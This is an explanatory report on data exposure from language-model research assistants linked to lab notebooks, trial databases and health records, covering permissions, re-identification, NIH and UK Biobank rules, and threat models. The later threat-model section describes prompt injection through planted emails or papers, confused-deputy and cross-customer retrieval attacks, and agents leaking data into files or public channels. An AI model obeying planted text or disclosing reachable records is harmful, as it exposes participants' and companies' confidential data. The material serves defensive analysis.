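# Data exposure from language-model assistants with access to sensitive research records

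## What is a research assistant built on a language model, and what can it reach?

A research assistant built on a language model is software that answers questions in ordinary language and can search the records of a laboratory, clinical trial or hospital while doing so. Scientists use such assistants to summarise experiments, compare results with published papers, draft protocols and run analyses. The direct link to these records is fairly new. When Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025, it wrote that scientists had until recently used its Claude assistant mostly for single tasks, such as writing statistical code or summarising papers.

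The assistant is built on a large language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict words in sequence. The model works from its context window, which is all the text it is given when it produces its next output. The window holds the user's question, the earlier conversation, any documents the software has fetched, and the standing instructions of the operator (the organisation that runs the assistant). In the documentation for its Discovery research platform, Microsoft calls these instructions the system message and gives the example of a rule against content that could cause harm. Microsoft also warns that as a long conversation nears the window's size limit, the software may condense earlier parts, which can change or remove details. The trained model contains no copy of a given laboratory's notebook, but text from a laboratory record can appear in an answer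 once it has entered the window. Exposure therefore depends on which records enter the window and who can see the answers.

### One question, from request to answer

One sample request in Anthropic's *Using the Benchling connector in Claude* is to compare the IC50 results of a scientist's last two experiments with recent papers on AAV stability. (IC50 is the concentration at which a substance halves some biological activity; AAV is adeno-associated virus, a common carrier for gene therapies.) The experiments are in Benchling, an online platform where biotechnology companies keep notebooks and results, and the papers are in PubMed, the public index of biomedical literature.

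The scientist types the question, and the assistant's software places it in the context window with the operator's instructions and a description of the available tools. The context window already holds one copy of potentially confidential information, since the question shows what the company is working on.

The model can reach Benchling only through a connector, which is software that lets an assistant query or change another system. The model writes a request, and the connector carries it out. This connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such links. The scientist has already signed in to Benchling, and Benchling runs the query under that account.

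The connector then carries out retrieval, the search for relevant material, which can cover experimental results, notebook text, attachments and structured records such as the inventory. Benchling's software gathers what seems relevant and returns an answer or report to Claude, whose context window then holds material from the notebook. Benchling states on its help page that no data is stored externally and that data stays at all times in the customer's tenant, the customer's own partition of the service. But the same page describes this return of information to the model, and Anthropic states in its connector documentation that it logs the parameters and responses of tool calls. These statements are compatible only if Benchling is referring to the database itself and not to extracts from it. A research office that read only Benchling's assurance would misunderstand where notebook text can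 end up.

The literature search sends data out to a public database. Benchling has described how its own AI agent, a separate product from Claude that does a similar job, queries PubMed. The agent draws search terms from the conversation, such as a keyword or the name of a gene or protein. The connector sends those terms to the database without account details or other customer data, and keeps no copy of them. The chat session does keep the result, and Benchling makes no promises about what the database's operators log. A search term alone can reveal a drug target that the company has not announced. The search returns text by outside authors, which enters the same context window as the notebook material.

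Finally, the model writes the comparison, with links to the source entries. The answer stays in the conversation history and in any slide, email or shared channel the scientist copies it to.

The assistant described so far only reads data. An assistant that also takes actions by itself is an agent, and a small change can turn an assistant into one. The connector's directory entry, Anthropic's *Benchling*, lists three tools, and the name of one indicates that it edits notebook entries. In its training material for administrators, Anthropic treats write access as riskier than read access because it lets Claude, acting as the member, change or overwrite information. In Cowork, Anthropic's workspace for agents, a person confirms each write unless the organisation has enabled a setting that always allows writes.

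### How retrieval finds a record

Older search tools match keywords, but many assistants also search by meaning. This matters for exposure because a person can come across a document without knowing its title or that it exists. Microsoft describes the method in its documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with an organisation's files and email. The software turns content into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and places content with similar meanings close together. A search for an email that praised a supplier's design work therefore also covers words such as "elated" and "amazed".

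When a user enters a prompt, Copilot searches an index of text-based files across the whole organisation and adds what it finds to the prompt. It sends the enlarged prompt to the language model, then checks the response against the index and the organisation's data again before returning it. Copilot shows users only results they already have permission to open.

Other products differ in where they keep the searchable copy. A second Microsoft document, a white paper on rival assistants, describes two kinds of connector. Federated connectors query the source system for each request, while synced connectors copy files or text from the source into the supplier's own store. With a synced copy, a change of permissions at the source may take effect only after the next synchronisation. Until then, a researcher who has left a trial team could still get answers from its files.

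### What current products connect to

Claude for Life Sciences started with connectors to Benchling, PubMed, the single-cell analysis company 10x Genomics and Synapse.org, a platform for sharing biomedical data, among others. Claude could already connect to general office systems such as SharePoint, Outlook and Google Workspace, and to the data platforms Databricks and Snowflake. These general connections deserve as much attention as the scientific ones, since a consent form or a spreadsheet of participants may well be stored in a shared folder or attached to an email.

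The Synapse connector can reach some controlled-access data, which is research data released only to approved people for approved purposes. Anthropic's *Using the Synapse.org Connector in Claude* explains that each project's access rules apply and that some data requires approval from Synapse's governance team. Authorised users can also see a project's folder structure, its metadata and the processing history of its files.

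In January 2026, Anthropic's *Advancing Claude in healthcare and the life sciences* announced a connector to Medidata, which makes software for running clinical trials. The connector gives Claude access to an organisation's trial data, enrolment information and performance figures for each trial site. Trial data can include a separate entry for each participant. In the same announcement, Anthropic said individual subscribers in the United States could connect their own laboratory results and health records.

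Claude Science followed in June. It is an app in which a coordinating agent plans an analysis, runs code and can start other agents. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), the app runs on the laboratory's own computers, so large or sensitive datasets need not leave them, and it sends Claude only the context that each step needs. This reduces the data that leaves the laboratory, but Anthropic still processes the content of prompts and responses under its standard retention terms, according to its *Claude Science (beta)*. If a step needs twenty rows of a patient table in the prompt, those twenty rows go to Anthropic. A trusted research environment is stricter. Approved researchers analyse sensitive data inside a closed computing environment, and only checked results may leave. The genomics company Helix, quoted on the product page,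 has linked Claude Science to a dataset of more than 500,000 clinical and genetic records so that researchers can discover its data in the app. The quotation does not specify whether they see individual entries or only summaries.

OpenAI's equivalent began with a specialised model, GPT‑Rosalind. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced it in April for approved customers in the United States, with a plugin that reaches more than 50 public databases and tools. In September, OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide. The sensitive material comes from users rather than from the public databases, which pose little confidentiality risk in themselves. Users can supply a good deal of it through Rosalind Workbench, which is still in research preview. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind*, the workbench takes in sequencing files and sample details and combines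 a laboratory's own results with published evidence.

Google's tools lean further towards public sources. Kohli and Matias's *Gemini for Science* introduced a bundle that draws on more than 30 life-science databases and tools, alongside experiments that generate hypotheses and search the literature. Google gives institutions wider reach, and the version of its Gemini model offered to the US National Laboratories can draw on technical reports, code, and organisational and scientific datasets.

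Microsoft made Discovery generally available in June 2026. Customers use it to build teams of agents and connect them to institutional knowledge and experimental data. Microsoft reports that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has also connected them to laboratory automation. In documentation written during the preview, Microsoft describes a component that saves objectives, intermediate results and decisions from one session to the next, so material from an early session may still be available much later. Microsoft also tells customers not to enter regulated or highly sensitive data without appropriate controls and agreements.

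Links between research platforms and other software now run in both directions. Benchling (2026) announced in April that scientists could query its records from Claude, ChatGPT or a company's own tools, and that Benchling's agents could draw on SharePoint, Snowflake and the note-taking service Notion. An organisation therefore has to follow each connection to the next system, and sometimes to the one after that, to know what its assistant can reach.

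### Why inherited permissions do not settle the matter

Suppliers offer similar reassurances about this access. Anthropic says that Claude inherits each person's permissions from the connected service, so the connector cannot reach a file that the person cannot open in the source system. Benchling (2025) adds that its audit logs carry over too. The principle is sound, and it prevents the crudest failure, in which an assistant shows every user all the records.

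Some evidence suggests that assistants mostly respect users' file permissions. On 18 May 2026 Microsoft asked Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise to summarise the same SharePoint file under various conditions. When the user had no access to the file, none of the four could open it, although the ChatGPT and Gemini results depend on the last synchronisation if a customer uses synced connectors. In another test, administrators had restricted the site to certain groups, and the user was outside them. Claude reported finding the file and gave a high-level summary based on search metadata, while the other three gave no access. This shows that an assistant can disclose a description of a file without disclosing the file itself. Microsoft wrote the paper to promote Copilot over its competitors, and a handful of trials with one request is too few to estimate a failure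 rate.

By design, an assistant does not always inherit its user's permissions. Some custom connectors use a single shared credential instead of each person's own sign-in. Claude Tag, which works inside the messaging service Slack, acts in channels under its own service accounts, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai Documentation*. A user can also bring results from personal connectors into such a channel. Software screens these results for sensitive content such as health information, but Anthropic cautions that the screening is not a guarantee and does not check whether the other people in the channel have the same access. A colleague can therefore read a record they had no right to open, even when every permission check works correctly.

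Even when an assistant correctly inherits its user's permissions, it can make those permissions expose more in practice. Reachable records are all the records that an assistant could read with the permissions it holds, whether or not the task needs them. For most employees, that set is larger than they realise. Minasyan (2025), writing for Microsoft in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, attributes most internal oversharing to configuration rather than malice: sites open to the whole organisation, sharing options that default to everyone, and folders whose permissions no longer match those of the surrounding site. Such mistakes can go unnoticed for years because nobody looks through the folders. An assistant that searches by meaning can reveal their contents in reply to an innocent question, and can combine fragments from many files that a person would have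 needed days to find. Minasyan describes existing gaps as being "amplified" in this way.

Microsoft's documentation describes one limit on this. A link that works for everyone in the organisation does not by itself put a file into the organisation-wide index; the file enters a user's index once that user has opened the link. This limit does not apply to files on a site that is open to everyone.

Permissions also don't control how an assistant mixes sources. In the AAV example, notebook results and text by strangers shared one context window. A scientist reading a paper alongside a notebook would not let odd instructions in the paper affect the notebook, but a language model takes in both as text and may follow an instruction in the paper as if the user had given it. This is called prompt injection, and it can let an outsider exploit a scientist's legitimate access without any change to the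 permissions.

### Three kinds of exposure

The disclosures described so far happen while the assistant is running. The software retrieves a record into the context window, and then an answer, message, file or request to another system carries its content to someone who is not entitled to it. A permission error, a manipulative user or planted text can cause this within seconds of the connector being switched on.

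Data held by the provider is a separate source of exposure. Conversation histories, tool-call logs and synced copies sit on the provider's systems, where a breach, a legal demand or an employee could expose them. The provider may also hold credentials. Anthropic, for example, stores those for remote connectors in an encrypted vault and retrieves them when a request requires them. The usual controls on suppliers, such as retention limits, contracts and security audits, apply much as they do to any cloud service.

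A model can memorise sensitive text during training and later reproduce parts of it for an unrelated user. Suppliers have largely addressed this risk by contract. Anthropic does not train on data from its Team and Enterprise plans, and trains on consumers' data only if they explicitly opt in. Microsoft does not use Copilot prompts, responses or retrieved data to train its foundation models. Outsiders can do little to check these promises. The terms also depend on the account, so a scientist who connects laboratory files through a personal subscription is covered by the consumer terms.

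A promise not to train on the data does not limit what an assistant discloses during a conversation, though buyers can easily assume it does. What follows is mainly about disclosure while the assistant is running.

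## Which research records are sensitive, and what do their rules say about AI tools?

A research record is sensitive if disclosing it would harm somebody, such as a patient, a company, another scientist or a member of the public. An assistant can have access to several kinds of sensitive record at once, each with its own rules. Some of those rules already limit what a researcher may type into an AI tool, so a researcher can break them even when nobody attacks the tool.

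### The harm in each kind of record

Participant-level data has one entry for each person studied, rather than totals and averages. In health research, an entry may hold diagnoses, test results, survey answers and a genome. The draft Controlled-Access Data Policy from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2025) lists stigmatising traits, illegal behaviour and harm to whole groups as reasons to consider extra controls. People can do little after a disclosure because they can't replace a genome as they would a password. A genome also contains information about relatives who never joined the study.

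In June, NIH (2026) announced that its All of Us programme now offers scientists data from more than 747,000 people, with more than 535,000 whole genomes linked to nearly 482,000 health records. Governments also treat collections this large as a security matter. A US Justice Department rule, listed in Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes, has restricted the brokering of Americans' bulk sensitive data to "countries of concern" since April 2025. In Britain, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) covers how government-funded holders of genomic data should decide who gets access.

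Exposure of unpublished results or trade secrets harms their owner. A competitor who learns of a drug target can start work on it, early publication can prevent an inventor from getting a patent in many countries, and a trade secret loses its legal protection once it is public. How much a type of record matters depends on the organisation. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory in California, treats "pre-publication open research" as non-sensitive work that suits its CBorg AI service, but a biotechnology company would be unlikely to treat its own unpublished assays that way.

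A reviewer who pastes a manuscript or grant application into an assistant discloses another team's ideas before that team has published or won funding, and the team may never find out. If the assistant is connected to the reviewer's email, it can retrieve the document from an attachment even if the reviewer never pastes it.

Export-controlled and hazardous research can harm people with no connection to the laboratory. Export laws restrict the transfer of certain technical information to foreign countries and, in some cases, to foreign nationals within the country, so showing an assistant's answer to a foreign colleague in the same building can be illegal. Details of work on dangerous pathogens could help someone cause an outbreak, and removing names from the records does not reduce that risk. The US government issued a new policy on high-risk life-sciences research in July 2026. According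 to Harvard Medical School, NIH is keeping some potentially dangerous experiments on hold until it has set its own requirements under that policy.

### Why removing names is not enough

The usual safeguard for participant-level data is de-identification. US health-privacy rules under HIPAA let an organisation either remove 18 listed kinds of identifier or have an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Identification is still possible under either option, because a combination of ordinary facts can single out a person even without a name.

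In an invented study, researchers hold a table of entries on 1,200 adults. They have deleted names, addresses and record numbers but kept each person's age, district, main diagnosis and whether they have ever been treated for depression. A neighbour has read a newspaper story about a 52-year-old in the district of Eastmoor who has Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder, and who mentions taking part in the study. The neighbour can narrow the table down as follows.

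| What the neighbour knows | Entries that still match |
|---|---|
| The person took part in the study | 1,200 |
| The person lives in Eastmoor | 40 |
| The person is 52 | 3 |
| The person has Fabry disease | 1 |

The last entry includes the answer about depression, which the newspaper did not print. Removing the 18 identifiers would have helped, since the list covers places smaller than a state. But in a small state, age and a rare diagnosis alone may leave a few possible people, and a second news story could distinguish between them.

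The newspaper contributed as much as the table to identifying the person in Eastmoor. That fits an argument from the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB), a coalition of 20 scientific societies. FASEB's *Response to Request for Information on Draft NIH Controlled-Access Data Policy* (2026) cites a toolkit on health records to argue that a small dataset does not in itself raise the risk. It attributes the risk to a close match between the protected data and public data. A larger study would have done little to protect the person in Eastmoor, because few people anywhere share all three traits. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) adds the analyst's capability to the list of factors, alongside context and the potential for linking datasets, in its *Response to RFI NOT-OD-26-023* (2026). An assistant that can search both the news and a trial database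 raises that capability for every user.

Withholding individual entries does not fully protect participants. Suppose the study's assistant gives only counts and refuses any count below five. A user asks how many participants in Eastmoor have had treatment for depression, and the answer is nine. The user then asks for the same count without people who have Fabry disease, and the answer is eight. The rule allows both answers, but the difference between them reveals that the only participant with Fabry disease has had treatment for depression.

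Statisticians call this differencing, and they knew of it long before language models. An assistant makes accidental differencing easier because it will answer any number of slightly different questions. Checking each answer separately cannot catch it. The two questions might come a week apart, or from two colleagues who later share their answers.

The All of Us Research Program's *All of Us Agreements and Policy Glossary* classifies information as identifiable and sensitive if there is even a very small risk that someone could deduce a person's identity from some combination of the information, a request for it and other available sources. Including the request matters for assistants because a user who asks about a 52-year-old with Fabry disease in Eastmoor has already given the provider most of a description of that person, whatever the answer is.

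### When a prompt is itself the breach

Scientists must file a Data Access Request to get controlled-access genomic data from NIH. NIH's *Scientific Data Sharing* describes responsibility for the data as shared between NIH, the approved investigators and their institutions. The investigators also accept the Data Use Certification, an agreement whose non-transferability clause forbids them to pass the data, or anything that counts as derived from it, to any person or organisation not identified in the request, unless NIH approves in writing.

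In March 2025, NIH addressed AI tools directly in *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), a policy notice with the number NOT-OD-25-081. Under the notice, sharing controlled-access data with public generative AI tools "via prompts or other user interfaces" violates the clause. NIH's summary of the notice (2025) counts such tools among the "unauthorized users".

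A prompt can therefore be an unauthorised disclosure even when there is no attacker. Suppose an approved scientist pastes twenty rows of controlled-access genomic data into a public chatbot and asks for help with a plot. The scientist breaks the agreement covering the data by sending the prompt, even though they are allowed to see the rows and no stranger ever reads the conversation.

A supplier's promise not to train on prompts does not satisfy the clause, which forbids distribution of any kind. Inherited permissions do not satisfy it either, because they do not establish whether the provider may receive a file's contents. With a connector, a general question about a project can send controlled rows to the provider without the scientist noticing.

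The same notice covers models that approved users develop from the data. NIH counts such a model and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, as derived data. Approved users may continue developing generative models if NIH has approved that use. They may share the models, including any assistant trained on these genomes, only with collaborators who are also approved users. They may not keep the models after the project closes, though they can apply to renew an expiring project. NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), published two months after the notice, explains that NIH is worried about memorisation. It calls the restriction a temporary pause and asks for advice on techniques that could make sharing safe. The restriction lasts until NIH issues further guidance.

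### How other data holders draw the line

UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on about half a million volunteers. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* forbids researchers from feeding participant-level data into a publicly available generative model, directly or indirectly. They must also keep the data from getting into one by accident, which could happen if they post it to the code-sharing site GitHub and a developer collects it for training. Researchers are legally obliged to follow these rules.

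Researchers who train a model on UK Biobank's participant-level data own the model and may offer it to others, provided they return its parameters to UK Biobank. Before sharing it, they must determine whether it could reproduce participants' data in whole or in part, generate equivalent data (real or synthetic), or otherwise give users something comparable to the data. If it could, UK Biobank treats sharing the model as giving direct access to the data, which it does not permit.

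This test is more permissive than NIH's blanket pause and probably closer to the risk, since a model that predicts one disease score is much less likely to leak entries than one that writes text. But it is demanding for the researcher, who has to rule out leaks that a skilled outsider might find later. UK Biobank also applies its minimum-number rules to a trained model's outputs. As the Eastmoor counts show, such a rule prevents crude disclosures but not those that take two questions to obtain.

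All of Us sorts its data into tiers, with less masking and stricter entry requirements at each step up.

| Tier | What it holds | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Summary statistics only | Anyone |
| Registered | Individual-level health records, surveys, wearable-device data and measurements, with more detail blurred or removed | Researchers with credentials for the tier |
| Controlled | More detailed individual-level data, including genomes | Researchers with credentials for the tier |
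| Controlled Plus | More sensitive and detailed types of data for specialised projects | Researchers who complete further application steps |

Credentials for Controlled Plus are separate from those for the Registered and Controlled tiers. If two colleagues with different credentials share one assistant, its software has to keep their material apart, including in saved conversations.

Berkeley Lab specifies which information staff may use with each AI tool. For laboratory work, staff may use tools and subscriptions that the laboratory provides, but not free or self-paid ones. They may use CBorg for non-sensitive work. They may use Google's Gemini, inside the laboratory's Workspace account, for moderately sensitive material such as finance records without personal details. Staff with the right approval can also use Gemini for controlled unclassified information, a US government category for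 material that is not secret but needs protection. Everything more sensitive, including export-controlled work, needs individual approval from the laboratory's IT policy office.

The laboratory's rules also cover tools that people forget are AI tools. Outside AI bots are banned from Zoom meetings, and staff need approval to use Zoom's own transcription or summaries for sensitive discussions. The laboratory's guidance is the most practical of these rules for a scientist who needs a quick answer, because it names products. But a list of products goes out of date quickly, and a familiar product can do much more once someone turns on a new connector.

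### Institutional contracts and agents

NIH and UK Biobank both wrote their prohibitions for "public" or "publicly available" tools. Many institutions now buy assistants under contracts that limit how long data is kept and prohibit training on it. It is unclear whether these assistants count as public.

There is a reasonable case that sensitive records can be held on a company's servers under the right terms. Berkeley Lab, for example, requires suppliers that host its data to protect it against unauthorised access and to accept liability, which is much stricter than the terms of a free chatbot. NIH also has a position statement on storing and analysing controlled-access data with cloud computing.

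NIH's wording could also cover contracted assistants. It gives "third party tools" as its example of public ones, and a contracted assistant still comes from a third party. The underlying clause also covers any organisation not named in the access request, however good its contract. The stricter reading seems safer for now. A laboratory that wants to use a contracted assistant on these data should ask NIH in writing first, since it could lose access to the data if it makes a mistake.

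NIH already accepts one kind of outside processing, which gives some idea of what it might want from an AI assistant. In limited cases, approved users may upload controlled-access genotypes to an imputation server, which fills in missing parts of a genome by comparing it with a reference set. The server encrypts the results and deletes the data after seven days, and NIH regards this arrangement as consistent with non-transferability. NIH has also asked for comments on letting approved users run their own servers, provided NIH or another federal agency funds or operates them. A commercial assistant could probably match the encryption and perhaps the deletion, but not the federal funding or operation.

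UK Biobank's wording is also ambiguous. Its rule prohibits feeding data to a public model or enabling the model to incorporate it. Text in a context window does not become part of the model unless the provider later trains on it, so someone could argue that the rule allows researchers to include the data in prompts to a provider that never trains on them. But the word "feed" suggests that the rule prohibits these prompts too.

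Agents raise harder problems, because the people who wrote these rules had human users in mind. The All of Us glossary defines an authorised user as "a person". The NIH notice does not settle whether an agent with its own service account acts as the scientist or as a separate recipient. It also does not mention search indexes or an agent's saved notes, though both can hold details from the original data. At the end of a project, approved users must destroy the data and what they derived from it, so they would have to find every copy the agent had made.

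The rules are clearer about who is responsible for a disclosure than about what is permitted. UK Biobank's ban covers inadvertent disclosure, so a researcher whose agent sends participant-level data to a public model would have little defence in saying they hadn't asked it to.

### NIH's draft policy and the objections to it

The NIH notice protects only data that scientists obtain from NIH's controlled-access repositories, so it does not cover a new trial's spreadsheet in a university's shared folder. NIH's draft Controlled-Access Data Policy, NOT-OD-26-023, would apply to all NIH-supported research that generates human data, with a few exceptions. It would require protection for 11 types of data throughout their life, even if they never enter a repository. The types include genomic data, personal health data, precise location, individual-level clinical trial data and images of the face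 or head. Researchers could share these data openly only if participants explicitly consented and an institutional review found the risk very low, or if federal law or an international agreement allowed it.

The draft is not yet in force. NIH released it on 17 December 2025 and took comments until 18 March 2026. Harvard Medical School's list, which has entries up to mid-November 2026, shows it as still under consideration. Following an executive order, NIH announced in October, in *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), that federal documents would use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so a search for the old term may miss newer rules, including a final version of this draft.

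Neither the draft's requirements nor its questions to the public mention AI. The draft would still affect assistants, because a university that must protect a spreadsheet wherever it is stored would have to consider which software can search it. NIH also suggests in the draft that it may advise against controls on summary results, including those from clinical trials. That is sensible for a fixed table in a journal, but less so for an assistant that computes new summaries on request, because users can choose which summaries to compare.

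NIH received 142 responses and published them in *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). Commenters often complained that the draft was too broad. FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, observed that it covers nearly all NIH-supported research on human data. FASEB attributed much of this breadth to the definition of personal health data and warned of harm to open science. It also asked who must protect data held outside repositories, and whether repositories have room for the data they will receive. The question of who is responsible is the most pressing one for a university with an assistant connected to its shared drives.

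Others objected to the security standard, NIST SP 800-171, which the US government wrote for its own controlled unclassified information. Lucina Uddin of the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that scientists with fewer resources cannot easily meet it, and that requiring it for de-identified data "effectively prevents data sharing". Susan Tapert of the University of California, San Diego, who helps lead several large studies of young people, supported protecting privacy but called a blanket requirement disproportionate.

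AMIA wants NIH to replace fixed categories with a judgement of each dataset's context, safeguards and intended use. The Eastmoor example supports AMIA's scientific argument, because the danger came from a combination of facts and not from any one type of data. But fixed categories are more practical for assistants, because an administrator can block a connector from every folder of genomic data in an afternoon, while no setting can flag that a particular age and diagnosis will identify someone once a newspaper prints the other details. A workable policy probably needs fixed categories as a minimum, with a judgement of context added to them.

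AMIA also came closest to raising the question of assistants. It asked NIH to provide explicitly for secure AI development and to clarify whether secure forms of access meet the policy's requirements. Its examples were data enclaves, which are much like trusted research environments, and federated analysis, which runs the computation where each dataset is held so that the entries don't have to move.

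## Who might make an assistant disclose records, and what must they control?

A threat model describes how a system could fail, who could cause the failure and what that person would need. Rules on sensitive research records determine who may receive them, and a threat model covers how the records could reach anyone else. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen security and privacy practitioners reduce the exercise to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong with it, how to respond, and whether the response was good enough. An organisation that chooses safeguards before answering the first two may guard against the wrong person.

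### The parts of a threat model

In a hypothetical example, a hospital is running a clinical trial with 5,000 participants. A coordinator whose job includes scheduling visits asks an assistant to draft reminders for the 12 participants due next week. The assistant's account can read all 5,000 entries in the trial database. The assistant also reads the coordinator's email, including messages from outside the hospital, and searches the web. It cannot send email or edit the database, so the coordinator copies the reminders out of the chat window.

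The asset in a threat model is whatever the organisation wants to protect. At this hospital, it is the participants' health information and the fact that they are in the trial. The reachable records are the 5,000 entries and anything participants have emailed to the coordinator, and they determine how much of the asset the assistant could expose. The attacker's position is what the attacker can already see and change. The way in is the route by which the attacker's words enter the context window, such as an email or a typed question. The way out is the route by which information reaches someone who isn't entitled to it.

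The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. According to an OECD summary, the goals concern a system's availability, integrity or privacy. Disclosing records is a privacy failure, while a planted instruction that made the assistant change a participant's visit date would cause an integrity failure.

A threat model also has to define what counts as failure, and a narrow definition will miss leaks. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) separates explicit leakage, where a reply states the protected fact, from implicit leakage, where the conversation gives enough clues to work it out. If an assistant mentions a prescription for sertraline and repeated psychotherapy sessions, it has disclosed depression without using the word. To detect implicit leakage, the attacker's model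 guesses the fact several times from slightly altered versions of the conversation. If the same guess comes up often enough and is correct, the auditor records a leak.

Some disclosures never appear in an assistant's answer. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) survey research on agents that work with data and ask whether an adversary sees only the final answer or also the steps before it, such as database queries, retrieved rows, text passed to tools and notes saved to memory. If the trial assistant puts a participant's name and diagnosis into a web search and then writes a discreet reminder, a check on the reminder will miss the disclosure. Lahjouji and Colaco also count leaks of a database's structure, since the names of its tables and columns can reveal what an organisation records about people even if no row leaves the database.

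### Five positions

| Position | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider who plants text | Nothing inside the hospital, unless a way out carries it to them | An email, web page or document that the assistant may read |
| An authorised user who wants more than their entitlement | Every answer they receive | Every question, over as many turns as they like |
| Another customer of a shared service | Their own records and answers | Their own files, records and requests |
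| A supplier that handles the prompts | Prompts, retrieved text and tool calls, as far as its systems record them | The software and how long it keeps data |
| No attacker | The recipient sees whatever arrives | Nobody changes anything on purpose |

An outsider without an account can obtain records only if the assistant reads text the outsider has planted, the model follows it, and the assistant has both access to the records and a way to send them out. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) uses a common version of this threat model. It treats the user as trusted, outside providers of content as untrustworthy, and the agent as "honest but vulnerable", meaning that the agent is not working against the user but may mistake planted text for an instruction. These assumptions suit an attack by email, but they exclude from testing any misuse by the user, such as a coordinator looking up a neighbour.

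Das and colleagues instead treat the person in the conversation as the adversary. This person knows the assistant's public task but can't see the private profile it holds or its confidential instructions. In one of their scenarios, an insurance verifier is allowed to learn a patient's current diagnoses but not the patient's hereditary risks, and the assistant has both in its context window. The verifier can use each reply to refine the next question. The replies deliver the information directly, so the verifier doesn't need a separate channel to extract it.

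The hospital coordinator's situation differs from the verifier's because the coordinator's own permissions already cover all 5,000 participants. A search for a neighbour therefore passes every technical check, even though its purpose is wrong. A hospital that lets participants chat with the same assistant would also face the verifier's problem, since the assistant could read far more than the participant typing is allowed to.

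Another customer becomes a threat when a supplier serves many organisations from one system. The supplier has to keep each customer's records separate in its database, its search index and anything the assistant saves between conversations. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves a private budget for one user and, because its memory persists across sessions, later includes it in a reply to a different user. The second user could receive the budget without trying to obtain it.

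A supplier normally receives the prompts on its own systems, so it doesn't need to trick the assistant. Lahjouji and Colaco call a supplier "honest but curious" if it follows the agreed procedure while trying to learn more than it should. The hospital has more than one such supplier, since the company that runs the web search receives the search terms.

An assistant can disclose records without an attacker. This case is easy to leave out because the word "threat" suggests a person. The Manifesto warns against paying too much attention to adversaries, assets or techniques. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that security experts consider oversharing through Copilot a real risk. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents sometimes disclosed sensitive information in files they wrote or by posting in a public channel. Hiding the model's intermediate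 reasoning from users did not prevent this.

### The confused deputy

An outsider without an account can obtain records because the assistant has one. Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority gets it to use that authority on their behalf.

The name "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept statistics on its own use, so the company gave it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user typed the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing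 information.

The user had no right to change the billing file, and the compiler's code had been correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the permission attached to it, which the compiler had no way to keep apart. Hardy prefers to solve this with a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would write debugging output only with a token the user had supplied, and no user could supply one for the billing file.

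In an attack on the trial assistant, the request would come from a planted email but run under the coordinator's account, so the database would receive a valid query from a valid account. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise argues that, in companies, a valid credential may open a system but does not establish which actions are authorised, so security teams must also verify on whose behalf an agent acts.

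Hardy's solution requires a program that can tell one party's request from another's. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models cannot do this reliably, and calls them "inherently confusable". He recommends a principle from an online discussion, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. After reading an outside email, the trial assistant would have no access to the trial database, because the sender has none. That would stop the attack, but it would also stop the assistant from checking a participant's emailed question against the visit schedule, which is much of the reason a coordinator would want an assistant.

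*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) calls a deputy stochastic if it has more authority than the current request requires, nothing guarantees that it will choose the right authority to use, and it receives instructions and data through the same channel. Testing such a deputy can put a probable limit on its failure rate but cannot show that it will never fail. The paper therefore assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent's behaviour and examines what the rest of the system would still prevent.

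When a service stores records for many customers, each request usually names a customer, and the service checks that name against the list of customers the account may see. This check is adequate when fixed code chooses the name, but when a model chooses it, planted text can influence the choice, and one successful attack can reach the records of every customer on the list. Baig and colleagues ran 41 trials in which the agent had a plausible pretext for looking outside the intended scope. The agents requested out-of-scope records in 26 of them, and the service returned the records every time. Their remedy is to take the choice of customer away from the model.

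In the system studied, most accounts cover few customers, but some cover many. A research equivalent would be a contractor that runs trials for rival drug companies and gives one account access to all the trials. Text planted in one company's files could then lead the contractor's assistant to another company's results.

### Two tests for dangerous combinations

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a quick test for whether an outsider could exploit an assistant. The test checks for three features: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an assistant has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction, have the assistant collect the data and receive the result. An administrator can apply the test to a list of tools without knowing how well the model resists manipulation.

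Willison points out that a tool can pass information to an attacker without sending a message, by requesting a web page, loading an image or offering a link for the user to click. In July, Willison (2026) described a flaw in Claude's web-reading tool that let a demonstration attack extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed the flaw.

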